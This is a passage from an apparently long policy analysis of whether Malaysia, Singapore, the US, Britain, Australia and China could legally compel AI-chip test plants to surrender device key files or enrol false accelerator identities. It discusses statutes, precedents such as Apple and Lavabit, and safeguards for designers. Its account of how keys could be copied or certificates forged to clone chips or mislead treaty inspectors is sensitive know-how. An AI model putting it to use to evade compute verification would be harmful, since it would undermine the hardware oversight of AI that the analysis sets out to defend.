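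The Cyber Security Act 2024 could apply to a chip plant if the government designated the plant as critical infrastructure. The plant would then have to follow codes of practice, assess its risks, accept audits and report incidents. The section headings in Laws of Malaysia's *Cyber Security* include access to computerised data, obstruction and an obligation of secrecy. An investigator might use the Act to obtain the same key file as the police inspector. But the Act, like Taiwan's cyber security law, is a poor basis for ordering a false enrolment.

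None of these laws mentions making a false key or certificate, so the inspector would need a clearer power to order the 500 enrolments. The plant could ask the High Court to review his order, whereas the Suzhou plant would have no court to go to. However, Malaysian judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

### Security laws and emergencies

Malaysia's security laws give the state more ways to put pressure on the plant's staff, but do not clearly allow it to compel forgery. The Security Offences (Special Measures) Act 2012 lets the police hold a suspect for up to 28 days without charge and lets the Public Prosecutor authorise interception of communications. In urgent cases, a senior officer can intercept first and report afterwards. These powers depend on a suspected security offence. An engineer who refused to enrol false keys would not be committing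 one, but might still comply if threatened with detention, whether or not a court would later uphold it.

The secrecy duty would most likely come from the Official Secrets Act 1972. If a minister or authorised official classified the order, anyone at the plant who told AMD about it could face between one and seven years in prison. The official's certificate is conclusive, so the plant could not argue in court that the order should never have been secret. Customers of a Malaysian plant can therefore be less sure of hearing about a demand than customers of a plant in Taiwan, where a searched company can usually disclose the search.

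Under the National Security Council Act 2016, the government can declare part of Malaysia a security area. Security forces there can search without a warrant and take temporary possession of buildings and movable property. They could take over a signing machine and present false keys themselves. They could not do this secretly, because the government would have to declare a security area around one of the country's busiest industrial districts.

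A constitutional emergency would give the state its broadest powers. Under Article 150 the king, normally acting on the government's advice, may proclaim an emergency and issue ordinances with the force of law while parliament is not sitting. These ordinances can override most of the constitution, and the article is written to keep the courts from questioning them. During the Covid-19 emergency of 2021, one ordinance let the authorities take temporary possession of land, buildings and movable property. An ordinance could, in principle, require a plant to issue certificates. Malaysia would need a strong motive to do this, and it has no AI chip industry of its own to hide from an inspector. Its large data centres full of American accelerators make some motive conceivable, but China, as the home state of the Penang plant's owner, is the more obvious concern.

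### An instruction from the Chinese parent

Suppose Chinese intelligence officers visit Tongfu's headquarters in Nantong and ask for the device keys of chips tested at the Penang plant. Zhong Lun denies that China can bind the Malaysian subsidiary directly, and Carlsson reads the law more broadly, but nobody disputes that China can bind the parent. The parent could get the keys in several ways, which Malaysian law treats differently.

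Tongfu could tell the managing director in Penang to send the file. Malaysian law gives him good grounds to refuse. The Companies Act 2016 requires directors to act in the best interest of their own company, and a director appointed by a shareholder must not put that shareholder's wishes ahead of the company's interest. Giving away the main customer's keys would clearly harm the plant. But Tongfu could replace him with someone more willing, without having to give its real reason.

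The parent could also bypass the local managers. If its IT staff in Nantong have administrator access to the Penang servers, they could copy the file over the company network in seconds. If the Penang and Suzhou plants shared a key server, or backed up each other's files, the officers could take the keys in Suzhou under Chinese law. Tongfu's annual report describes closer coordination between the two plants but does not say whether they share computer systems. AMD could largely remove this risk by giving each plant a separate key supply and keeping production files off the parent's network.

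The plant's parent, Tongfu (通富微电), has a strong commercial reason to resist. It reports that a single customer, almost certainly AMD, accounted for 52 percent of its sales in 2025, or 14.6 billion yuan. If the forgery were discovered, Tongfu could lose that business and probably much of its other foreign work. This risk should make its managers argue with the officers, stall, or offer something less damaging. If they decided to comply, it would also give them a strong reason to hide what they had done.

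### Malaysian crimes that copying or forging might involve

The Computer Crimes Act 1997 is the obvious law for a prosecutor to use. Laws of Malaysia's *Computer Crimes* sets the penalty for unauthorised access at a fine of up to 50,000 ringgit, up to five years in prison, or both. An online guide, *Computer Crimes Act*, gives a maximum of ten years if the person intends a further serious offence, and seven years for unauthorised changes to a computer's contents. The Act applies to people of any nationality, inside or outside Malaysia, if the computer or data was in Malaysia at the time, so it covers an administrator in Nantong who copies the Penang file.

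The difficulty would be proving that the access was "unauthorised". Under the Act, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have the consent of someone who is. An engineer who copies the keys without the management's knowledge clearly meets this definition. If the managing director approves the copying, the defence can argue that the company owned the server and consented. The prosecutor would then have to show that AMD, not the plant, was entitled to decide who could read the keys. AMD could make the case much stronger, at almost no expense, by stating this explicitly in its contract with the plant.

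Sending the keys abroad might be a separate offence. The guide describes a ban on communicating access codes without authorisation, which carries up to three years in prison. A device key is less clearly an access code than a password is, because it proves a chip's identity and does not itself open a computer. But if a customer releases model weights to any device that proves it holds the key, a court could reasonably treat the key as a means of access.

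The Cybercrimes Bill 2026 may make prosecutions easier. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners says in its summary, *Cybercrimes Bill 2026*, that the bill consolidates and expands the existing offences. The bill also covers some conduct based on whether the person affected is a Malaysian citizen. That would do little for AMD, an American company, but the bill also covers computers and data in Malaysia.

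Copying a key is probably not forgery, because nobody makes a false document, but enrolling a false key is much closer to forgery. Malaysia's Penal Code defines "document" widely enough to cover a digital certificate, and a person can make a false document by dishonestly making it appear that someone else authorised it. A defence lawyer would answer that AMD's signing machine produced the certificate, so the signature is genuine and only the statement about the chip is untrue. The prosecutor could reply that AMD authorised the machine to sign only for real chips. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, but no known Malaysian case has tested it on a device certificate. If a plant reported working chips as scrap, a charge of falsifying accounts would be simpler.

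An order from Beijing would be no defence to any of these charges. Malaysian law recognises duress only when a threat makes the person reasonably fear instant death. A manager who copied the keys because he feared for his career, or for his parents in China, would still be guilty.

### Whom each state can reach

The two legal systems may forbid opposite things, but each can punish only the people it can get hold of.

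| Person | China's means of pressure | Malaysia's means of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Tongfu director or engineer in China | Direct orders, questioning, detention | Charges, with an arrest only if the person travels |
| Chinese citizen working in Penang | Duties as a citizen, relatives at home, punishment on return | Search, arrest, prosecution, loss of a work permit |
| Malaysian manager or engineer in Penang | The employer's power to dismiss, and arrest during visits to China | Search, arrest, prosecution |

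All nine members of Tongfu's board are Chinese nationals, according to the annual report, and two work for the firm that manages China's state chip investment fund. Malaysia could charge them, but Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. They could avoid arrest by staying out of Malaysia and any country that might send them there.

A Chinese engineer on assignment in Penang is in the hardest position, because Malaysian police can arrest her immediately and the Chinese authorities can pressure her parents. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group, has documented cases in which Chinese police pressed relatives to make suspects return from abroad. Those cases concerned fugitives and dissidents, and there is no sign that the method has been used at a chip plant, but they show that distance from China would not fully protect her. Malaysian engineers have less to fear, especially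 if their families live in Penang and they never travel to Nantong for training.

AMD could use these differences when it decides who may handle keys. It could require two people to approve any export of a key file or any change to the signing machine, at least one of them a Malaysian citizen with no close family in China. But choosing staff by nationality is unpleasant and may be legally risky, and a Malaysian can also take a bribe. AMD could achieve much the same without sorting the plant's employees by origin if it required the second approval to come from its own staff outside Malaysia and China.

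Malaysia's protections also depend on someone reporting the crime. Copying a key leaves the designer's totals unchanged, so the Malaysian police would probably learn of it only from an employee or a suspicious log. If the parent company secretly copied the file from Nantong, nobody in Malaysia might know.

### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Whether Malaysia would act against a large Chinese investor depends partly on politics. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced an immediate permit requirement for exporting American-origin high-performance AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through it. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 and required at least 30 days' notice of such shipments. Earlier that month the press had reported that the United States was considering limits on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because it suspected some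 chips were being sent on to China.

The timing suggests that Malaysia responded quickly to American pressure, though it also wants investment and so had its own reasons to keep smugglers out. Kamel (2025) reports in *AMD To Establish Malaysia As Hub For Advanced Chip Packaging And Design* that in May 2025 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim met AMD's chief executive by video and then publicly confirmed the company's plans to expand in Penang and Cyberjaya. A forgery scandal at AMD's main Malaysian plant would put those plans at risk, so the government would have good reason to help AMD investigate.

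In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised to align with American export controls. China's commerce ministry objected the next month. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to negotiate, which weakened its reason to keep the promise. China is also Malaysia's largest trading partner, and Malaysia could move away from Washington again if the pressures on it change.

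The permit rule could give AMD a useful record if it covers the Penang plant's output. The Malaysian government would learn from permit applications how many accelerators left the country and who was to receive them. AMD could compare those numbers with its certificates instead of relying only on the plant's production records. This would help catch false enrolments, but not clones. However, the ministry's announcement covered chips "of US origin", and it is unclear whether an accelerator designed in California, made in Taiwan and tested in Penang qualifies.

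## Singapore's powers over keys, computers and factories

Singapore's law on making companies decrypt their files is more explicit than Malaysia's or Taiwan's. Police can demand a test house's encryption password without a judge's approval, and a manager who refuses risks three years in prison. The law does not cover creating new chip identities. An emergency requisition law comes much closer to covering that, because it lets officials direct a business to perform "any service".

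### Memory, older chips and contract testing

Singapore's best-documented link to AI accelerators is memory. The American memory maker Micron (2026) reported in January 2026 that its Singapore plant for packaging high-bandwidth memory, which it called the country's first when construction began, was on track to add meaningfully to its supply in 2027. An accelerator's device key is in its processor, which receives the key at a different plant, so a memory plant normally cannot read or write the key.

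The memory plant could still put false serial numbers on its memory stacks. A designer could record which stacks went into which accelerator as an extra, weaker form of evidence, and false serial numbers would spoil that check. They would not let anyone clone an accelerator, because a serial number is not secret and cannot be used to sign anything.

Contract test houses are a more direct concern. UTAC is headquartered in Singapore, and STATS ChipPAC, owned by the Chinese company JCET, also operates there. Either could handle device keys if a designer sent it accelerators for final test. AMD does not list Singapore among the countries where it does most of its final testing, and it is unclear whether any other designer provisions accelerators there.

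Singapore's foundries, run by companies such as GlobalFoundries and UMC, make chips on older processes than accelerators need. However, some server boards use a separate security chip to check firmware and attest for the board, and that chip can be made on an older process. Anyone with its key could impersonate the board, but not an accelerator that has its own key.

Suppose a test house in Singapore finishes accelerators for an American designer. It has the same two products and unguarded signing machine as the hypothetical plant in Suzhou, but it encrypts its file of injected keys.

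### Who can give the orders

Fines are in Singapore dollars, and a court can impose a fine and a prison term together.

| Law | Trigger | Who approves | Maximum penalty | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Procedure Code, section 39 (computers) | Investigation of an arrestable offence | The investigating officer | $5,000 and six months, or $10,000 for a company | Ordinary judicial review |
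| Criminal Procedure Code, section 40 (decryption) | The same | The Public Prosecutor | $10,000 and three years, or $50,000 and ten years in some serious cases | Ordinary judicial review |
| Cybersecurity Act, section 23 | A serious and imminent threat to essential services, security, the economy or other listed interests | A minister | $50,000 and ten years | Ordinary judicial review |
| Requisition of Resources Act | Defence, public safety, essential supplies, or exercises for these | A minister activates the powers and an appointed authority gives the order | $10,000 and two years | Ordinary judicial review, plus appeals on compensation |
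| Internal Security Act | A person who might endanger security, public order or essential services | The President and a minister | Detention for two years at a time, with no trial | Procedure only |
| Official Secrets Act, section 5 | Disclosure of information an official gave in confidence | The Public Prosecutor must consent to a prosecution | $2,000 and two years | Criminal trial |

In an ordinary judicial review, the court asks whether an official acted illegally, irrationally or by an improper procedure. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, lists these grounds for challenging a minister's directions to telecoms companies. A judge could not use them to cancel an order just because it was unwise.

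### Demanding the password

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about the final users of servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips. Suppose that in a similar case, accelerators seized from smugglers answer challenges with the identities of chips already running in Japan, and police suspect that someone at the test house sold a copy of the key file.

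Section 39 applies to arrestable offences, which Singapore Statutes Online's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010* (2010) defines as those for which police may ordinarily arrest without a warrant. Serious fraud should qualify. LawPlayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 39* (2010) also requires officers to have reasonable cause to suspect that the plant's server contains evidence or was involved in the offence. They may then search the server, copy the key file and order whoever runs it to help them get in.

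"Computer" here has the broad definition in the *Computer Misuse Act 1993* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1993), which covers electronic and other data processing devices. That probably includes the signing machine and even an accelerator on the tester. As in Penang, police could therefore argue that they may read out any keys the test equipment can still access.

The copied file is encrypted, so the officers ask the Public Prosecutor for an order under section 40. With the order, they may require anyone they reasonably suspect of having the password to give them access to it, according to LawPlayer's *Power to access decryption information*. The people who run the server must provide reasonable technical help.

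The security manager faces the ten-year maximum for refusing only if the file contains evidence of certain listed offences with maximum sentences of at least five years. The list includes spying under the Official Secrets Act, which has a maximum of 14 years, but not fraud. Claiming to have lost the password may not help him, because a court presumes that someone who once had it still does, unless the evidence shows otherwise. A plant that routinely destroys old keys and passwords should therefore keep proof that it did.

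The manager's best argument is that the police do not need the password. Section 40 covers only what is necessary to decrypt data the investigation requires, and public keys and certificates are enough to identify a cloned chip. This argument is good if the police only want to know which chips they have seized, but weaker if they suspect a theft and want to see what the thief took.

No judge has to approve either step. The plant could apply for judicial review, but the police might have the keys before a court heard the case. Neither section forbids the plant from telling its customer. Both protect people who comply from liability for any resulting loss, so the designer probably could not sue the manager for obeying.

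With the password, the police could clone every chip in the file without further help from the plant. Doing so would go beyond the purpose of the two sections, which is to investigate an offence. The police still could not get the newer product's sealed keys.

Moving the file of device keys to a server in California might not protect it. Section 39 lets police search a foreign computer if someone in charge of it helps them gain access, or if they can reach it through a connection or stored password on a computer they have seized. Any login that lets the plant's staff read device keys could therefore let the police read them too. Officers can also change passwords to shut other users out, which could stop a chip designer from monitoring the plant remotely.

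### Demanding 500 new identities

The officers now bring 500 public keys for the plant to enrol, as in Suzhou. Under section 39, they can demand help only with getting into a computer and keeping others out. They can use the computer themselves, but only to search and copy data.

The closest wording in section 39 lets officers order a person to use a computer "only under such conditions" as they specify. An officer might make the 500 enrolments a condition of running the signing machine. A court would probably reject this, because the power is meant to restrict how people use a computer. Even if a court allowed it, the plant could comply by switching the machine off.

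Section 40 has a broader phrase, "reasonable technical and other assistance", but the assistance must help police access information that can decrypt data. A new certificate doesn't normally decrypt anything. An ingenious prosecutor could argue that a false identity "enables or facilitates" decryption, the wording in the section's definition, because some companies release the key to their model weights to any chip with a valid certificate. That argument is stronger for existing device keys than for new ones, because the police may demand access to decryption information and the 500 identities do not exist yet.

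The Cybersecurity Act is more open-ended. According to LawPlayer's *Emergency cybersecurity measures and requirements*, a minister can direct any organisation to take measures necessary to prevent, detect or counter a threat to a computer. The direction overrides contracts and most other legal duties. If foreign hackers were breaking into accelerators in Singapore's data centres and the government wanted 500 convincing decoys to attract them, false certificates for the decoys could count as a measure to detect a threat. The government would find it much harder to justify using false certificates to deceive a treaty inspector, because the inspector does not threaten any computer.

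The 2013 version of the minister's power covered "any threat" to national security, essential services, defence or foreign relations, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The current version requires a serious and imminent threat, but it also covers threats to the economy, public health, public safety and public order.

The wording of the requisition law fits the demand best. Section 16 of the *Requisition of Resources Act 1985* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1985) lets an appointed authority direct any business to "perform any service or carry out any work". The test house already issues certificates as a service. Section 12 also lets the authority take machines and equipment, which become government property once it takes possession. Officials could then run the signing machine themselves.

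A minister must activate these powers before they can be used. The minister can do so alone for up to seven days, which is more than enough time for 500 enrolments, but needs the President's approval for longer. Activation does not require a war, because the Act also allows it for exercises. Section 16 expressly covers work for exercises, although officials cannot requisition factory equipment for them. The authority must think the work necessary or expedient for one of the Act's purposes. "Defence" could plausibly include hiding military computing from a foreign inspector, so this test might not exclude even a plainly deceptive order.

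The Act is poorly suited to secrecy, however. Officials can announce requisitions by radio, television or siren. A company that has to give up property must notify anyone it knows to have an interest in that property. A designer that kept a legal interest in the signing machine would therefore have a right to know if the government took it. The Act creates no such right when officials leave the machine in place and order the plant to provide a service.

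The plant could claim payment for the 500 enrolments. A compensation board would settle any dispute, with an appeal to the High Court on questions of law. The board decides only about money. Payment for a service is based on the plant's expenses and the profit it might reasonably have made, which would not make up for losing the American designer as a customer.

### Silence and detention

An official could keep the designer from finding out by giving the manager the demand in confidence. Under section 5 of Singapore Statutes Online's *Official Secrets Act 1935* (1935), the manager would then commit an offence by telling anyone without authority, even if nobody had classified the demand. The designer's local representative could also be guilty for knowingly receiving the information, unless it came against his wishes. In one case, Singapore Police Force's *Man to Be Charged Under Official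 Secrets Act* (2021) announced stern warnings for six people who had received information and passed it on.

Section 9 of the Official Secrets Act also lets a minister who thinks it expedient in the public interest require anyone who controls a telecoms system to produce messages sent to or from other countries. Depending on how a court reads the definition, such a system might include a factory's own link to its customer abroad. If so, the minister could obtain any unencrypted key files sent over that link, without needing a criminal investigation or a judge's approval.

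The Internal Security Act could frighten an engineer into doing an enrolment, though it contains no power to order one. Under the Law Revision Commission's *Internal Security Act* (1960), in the version in force in January 2021, the government can detain a person for up to two years to prevent acts that would harm Singapore's security, and extend the detention repeatedly. It can also restrict where a person works. An advisory board hears the detainee's objections, and if it recommends release, the government needs the President's agreement to continue the detention.

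Courts can examine only whether the government followed the Internal Security Act's procedure. In December 1988 the Court of Appeal held that judges could examine the grounds for detention objectively, but Parliament reversed this within weeks. The Court of Appeal accepted the narrower test in *Teo Soh Lung v Minister of Home Affairs and Others* (1990). Refusing to forge a certificate is not an obvious threat to national security, but an engineer detained for refusing could not win release by persuading a judge of that.

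### Reasons to trust Singapore

Singapore has a strong commercial reason not to abuse these powers. Micron plans to invest about $24 billion over ten years in another plant there to make flash memory, and the deputy prime minister attended the groundbreaking. A forgery scandal could put similar investments at risk. But, as with Tongfu in Penang, this would also give officials a reason to hide a forgery.

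The courts' rulings are also public, and they are mixed. The government accused Tan Seet Eng of leading a football match-fixing ring and detained him under a separate law against serious crime. He lost his challenge in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in November 2015 (Legal Wires, *Tan Seet Eng v Attorney-General*). Conventus Law (2016) explains that the judges reviewed the minister's decision objectively and read the law as covering only threats of harm within Singapore. Police arrested Tan again within days, and in 2018 Parliament added a clause declaring the minister's decisions in such cases final.

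A designer can therefore reasonably expect a fair hearing in an ordinary dispute with its test house, and perhaps over a police demand that exceeds section 39. It has less reason to rely on the courts once the government treats the matter as one of national security. Public statutes show how broad the executive's powers are, but restraint in using them is harder to document because an official who decides not to give a secret order leaves no public record.

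Singapore's ties with the United States offer some reassurance to an American designer. The two countries' free trade agreement, in force since 2004, protects American investors against expropriation without compensation and lets them take disputes to arbitration. This could help a designer recover the value of a seized signing machine, but arbitration would come too late to stop the machine from issuing certificates. Singapore also lets American forces use its bases, though the two countries are not formal treaty allies. These close ties make Singapore less likely to forge identities to deceive Washington, but they would not reassure a Chinese inspector who feared that the two governments might arrange a forgery together.

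## Technical-assistance powers in the United States, Britain and Australia

A designer that trusted none of these Asian sites could move provisioning to the United States. Arizona could soon host every step from processing the blank wafer to issuing the chip's certificate. In October 2025 NVIDIA and TSMC showed the first Blackwell accelerator wafer made at TSMC's plant in Phoenix. The same month Amkor, an American test house, broke ground on a $7 billion packaging and test campus in nearby Peoria and planned to start production there in early 2028. NVIDIA has also named Siliconware Precision Industries as a partner for packaging and testing in Arizona.

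Moving a plant out of China would put it beyond the direct reach of China's duties to assist intelligence work, but would not remove the risk of compulsion. The United States, Britain and Australia all have laws that can make companies give technical help, and the American and British governments have used theirs against Apple. None of these laws mentions forging a chip's identity.

Britain and Australia finish few, if any, AI accelerators, but their laws can apply to some foreign suppliers. These laws also set out in more detail than American law what a government can make a company do.

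NVIDIA and AMD have their headquarters in California, so American law reaches them wherever their chips are tested. A court order for the designer's signing key would be more useful to the government than an order to any one plant. Moving fabrication and testing to Arizona therefore adds less to American power than it might seem, but it does put the designer, the foundry and the test house under one government, much as Taiwan hosts both the foundry and the test house.

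### The All Writs Act and Apple's signature

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled in a suspected gambling operation. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy a burden the order placed on it, and whether the FBI needed its help. The facts favoured the government because the company was a regulated utility, already used the same recording devices itself, and would be paid.

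In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open the work iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the order required Apple to write software that switched off this protection. Apple also had to sign the software, because an iPhone runs only system software with Apple's signature. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the burden was unreasonable, that Congress had never authorised such an order, and that making it write and sign code was compelled speech under the First Amendment. The government withdrew its request in March after someone else helped it open the phone, so no court ruled on these objections.

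In a footnote to one of its briefs, the Justice Department suggested that if Apple didn't want to do the work, it could hand over its source code and signing key instead. That suggestion matters more to chip designers than the order itself, because anyone holding a designer's signing key could certify as many false chips as they liked.

That same February, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused a similar request involving a drug dealer's iPhone. The phone ran an older system that Apple could get into without writing new software, and Apple had helped with at least 70 such phones. Orenstein held that the All Writs Act could not give the government a power that Congress had considered and not granted, and that the three factors did not justify the order anyway. The government appealed but dropped the case when someone supplied the passcode. Neither judge's decision binds other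 courts.

FBI agents investigating chip smugglers might want an Arizona test plant to enrol 500 false keys for decoy devices. The plant would be fairly close to the case if the smuggled chips had passed through it. The work would take an afternoon, far less than Apple's estimate, although a judge might also count the loss of customers who found out as part of the burden. The government would find necessity hardest to show, because the agents could ask the chip's designer instead.

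The plant would have a better free-speech argument than Apple did, because a certificate for a decoy states something false, whereas Apple's software would have been a real Apple program. If the government wanted the 500 identities to hide chips from a treaty inspector, the Act would not help it unless a court already had a case that the enrolment would support.

### Lavabit and the key file

For injected keys, the government would need only a copy of the key file. The closest American case involves Lavabit, a small email company in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the government obtained an order to record data about one account, widely understood to be Edward Snowden's. Lavabit encrypted its users' connections, so the government demanded the private key that protected all of them. A court order barred the owner, Ladar Levison, from telling his users.

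Levison handed over the key as 11 pages of tiny, barely legible print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did after two days. He then closed the company. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding, mainly because Levison had not properly raised his arguments in the lower court. The appeals court didn't decide whether the government may demand a key that exposes hundreds of thousands of people in order to watch one.

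A file of 100,000 device keys raises the same question, since nearly all the chips belong to people whom nobody suspects. The surveillance laws used against Lavabit apply to communications companies, but prosecutors could seek a test plant's file with an ordinary search warrant or a grand jury subpoena. The plant could ask a judge to narrow the demand to the chips under investigation. Recipients of a federal grand jury subpoena may normally disclose it, so the plant could warn the designer unless a court had separately ordered silence.

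Secrecy made a practical difference in Lavabit's case. GoDaddy, which had issued Lavabit's certificate, revoked it when the court unsealed records in October 2013 showing that an outsider had held the key. For two months before that, GoDaddy had no confirmed reason to act.

### Section 702 after its expansion and lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government order communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. One company argued before the secret court that oversees the programme that the law did not cover it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the company said it was neither an electronic communication service nor another communication provider with access to messages. The company won, and Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the law.

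The U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* defines the new category as "any other service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It excludes providers that serve mainly as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, argues that almost every American business fits the definition. It quotes Marc Zwillinger, a court-appointed adviser in the earlier case, who called the language overly broad.

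A test plant sells a service and has access to mail servers, so the law's wording seems to cover it too. The Justice Department told Congress that it would use the new category only for the type of provider in the court case, but that type is classified. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified* reproduces a Senate proposal to make this limit binding. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill, so a plant still can't tell from the public record whether the government thinks the law covers it.

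Under a Section 702 directive, the government can demand all the information, facilities or assistance needed to collect a target's communications secretly. It could argue that it needs a device key, or a false enrolment, to impersonate an accelerator abroad and receive the model weights that a foreign company sends to that accelerator. This is probably the best textual argument in American law for compelling a forgery, though no court has publicly ruled on it. The argument would not cover hiding chips from an inspector, because the government would not be collecting anyone's communications.

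*The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, but existing orders, authorisations and directives last until they expire. According to the Brennan Center, the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, which would keep the programme running until March 2027. Companies that received directives must still obey them, but can challenge them before the court, and risk contempt if they ignore its orders. Yahoo refused a directive during a similar gap in 2008 and lost in court.

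It is less clear whether the government could send a first directive to a test plant during the gap. The government could argue that the surviving authorisations allow this, because the repealed rules still apply to them.

*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled whether to do so by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Those orders can also require a named person to give technical help in secret, so a permanent lapse would restrict whom the government may target more than whom it may compel to help.

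### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 somewhat resembles Singapore's requisition law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize federal contracts for materials and services when necessary or appropriate for national defence. Title I clearly covers a test plant. If the Pentagon urgently needed 500 accelerators, the government could make the plant test them first, and the chips would leave with ordinary, genuine identities.

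The Act is poorly suited to an order for 500 certificates without any chips, because the certificates carry the designer's signature, which the plant has no right to sell. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that meeting the defence need another way would seriously disrupt the civilian market. Certificates cost almost nothing to make, so they would be hard to call scarce. Another part of the Act lets the government inspect company records, which might include a key file, but only for the Act's own purposes.

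Most of the Act is temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that do not expire, including the section that protects companies from damages claims when they obey an order. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the temporary provisions to 2031 but limit the Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

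### Australia's list of permitted acts

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 comes much closer to naming chip plants. It applies to "designated communications providers", a term that includes companies that make or supply components likely to go into network facilities or customer equipment for use in Australia, and corporations that make data-processing devices likely to be used there. A server containing an accelerator can connect to a telecoms network, so the company that makes the accelerator, or the test house that finishes it, could plausibly be covered even if its plant is in another country. However, Australia might struggle to enforce an order against a foreign plant with no Australian business.

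Agencies can ask for voluntary help or issue one of two compulsory notices. A technical assistance notice requires help that the company can already give. A technical capability notice can require a company to build a new ability to help, and needs the approval of two ministers. The Act lists the kinds of help that agencies may seek, including removing electronic protection, supplying technical information, installing software and modifying a service. Some of these are close to what officials would need from a test plant. For example, reading out a device key could count as supplying technical information, and adding a read-out step to the test program could count as installing software.

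The list also includes acts that conceal an agency's covert work, but the Act excludes false or misleading statements and dishonest conduct from this item. Enrolling a software key as a genuine chip appears to be such a statement. An agency could argue that the enrolment falls under another item, such as modifying a service, but a court would have good reason to reject that reading.

A second limit forbids notices that would create a "systemic weakness". The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, and specifically mentions actions that make systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective. An agency may still have a weakness introduced into a particular person's device, provided other people's information stays secure. Sabotaging the random number generator in every chip of one model would almost certainly break this rule, while copying the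 key of one suspect's accelerator probably would not. The 500 enrolments are harder to classify because they leave genuine chips intact but make the designer's certificates less reliable for everyone who checks them.

Before issuing most capability notices, the attorney-general must consult the company, normally for at least 28 days. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, and can seek judicial review of a notice. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission faces up to five years in prison. Exceptions include legal advice and complaints to oversight bodies.

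Published reports show that Australian police have mostly used voluntary requests. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the figures leave out ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, and a company may agree to a voluntary request knowing that a compulsory notice could follow.

### Britain's notices and the Apple dispute

British law has an unusually clear protection for device keys. Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets officials demand the key to encrypted information, normally with a judge's permission, and can make it a crime to reveal the demand. But it exempts any key intended only for making electronic signatures, as long as nobody has used it for anything else. A device key is therefore exempt if the chip uses it only to answer challenges, but not if the chip also uses it to decrypt data. Even then, the exemption wouldn't stop police from seeking the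 key file as evidence in a criminal case.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is broader. It lets the home secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval, give a telecoms or postal operator a "technical capability notice". The notice requires the operator to maintain the ability to help with warrants and other authorisations, and can require it to remove encryption that it applied itself. Telecoms operators include anyone who controls a telecommunication system in Britain, even if it is not open to the public. A test plant with its own network could therefore count as an operator, which is a much wider reading than Taiwan's wiretap law would allow.

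Whether such a notice could require a false enrolment again depends on the purpose. British agencies can obtain warrants to interfere with equipment to collect information. If they wanted to receive a company's data by impersonating an accelerator, they could argue that the help they needed included a supply of accepted identities. This argument has obvious gaps, because the Act describes removing protection and providing facilities, not vouching for a false device. Deceiving a treaty inspector would not normally involve a warrant to collect anything, so there would be no authorisation for the notice to support.

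In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple a notice aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps encryption keys on users' own devices. Apple withdrew the feature from British users that February. It also brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The government asked the tribunal to keep the existence of the claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025.

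The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), describe the later events. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American intelligence director, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported a new order, issued in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) also lists claims by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals.

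On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the argument that confirming this would damage national security. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson said the notice only required Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the notice's contents remain unpublished and that users outside Britain could still turn on the feature in late November.

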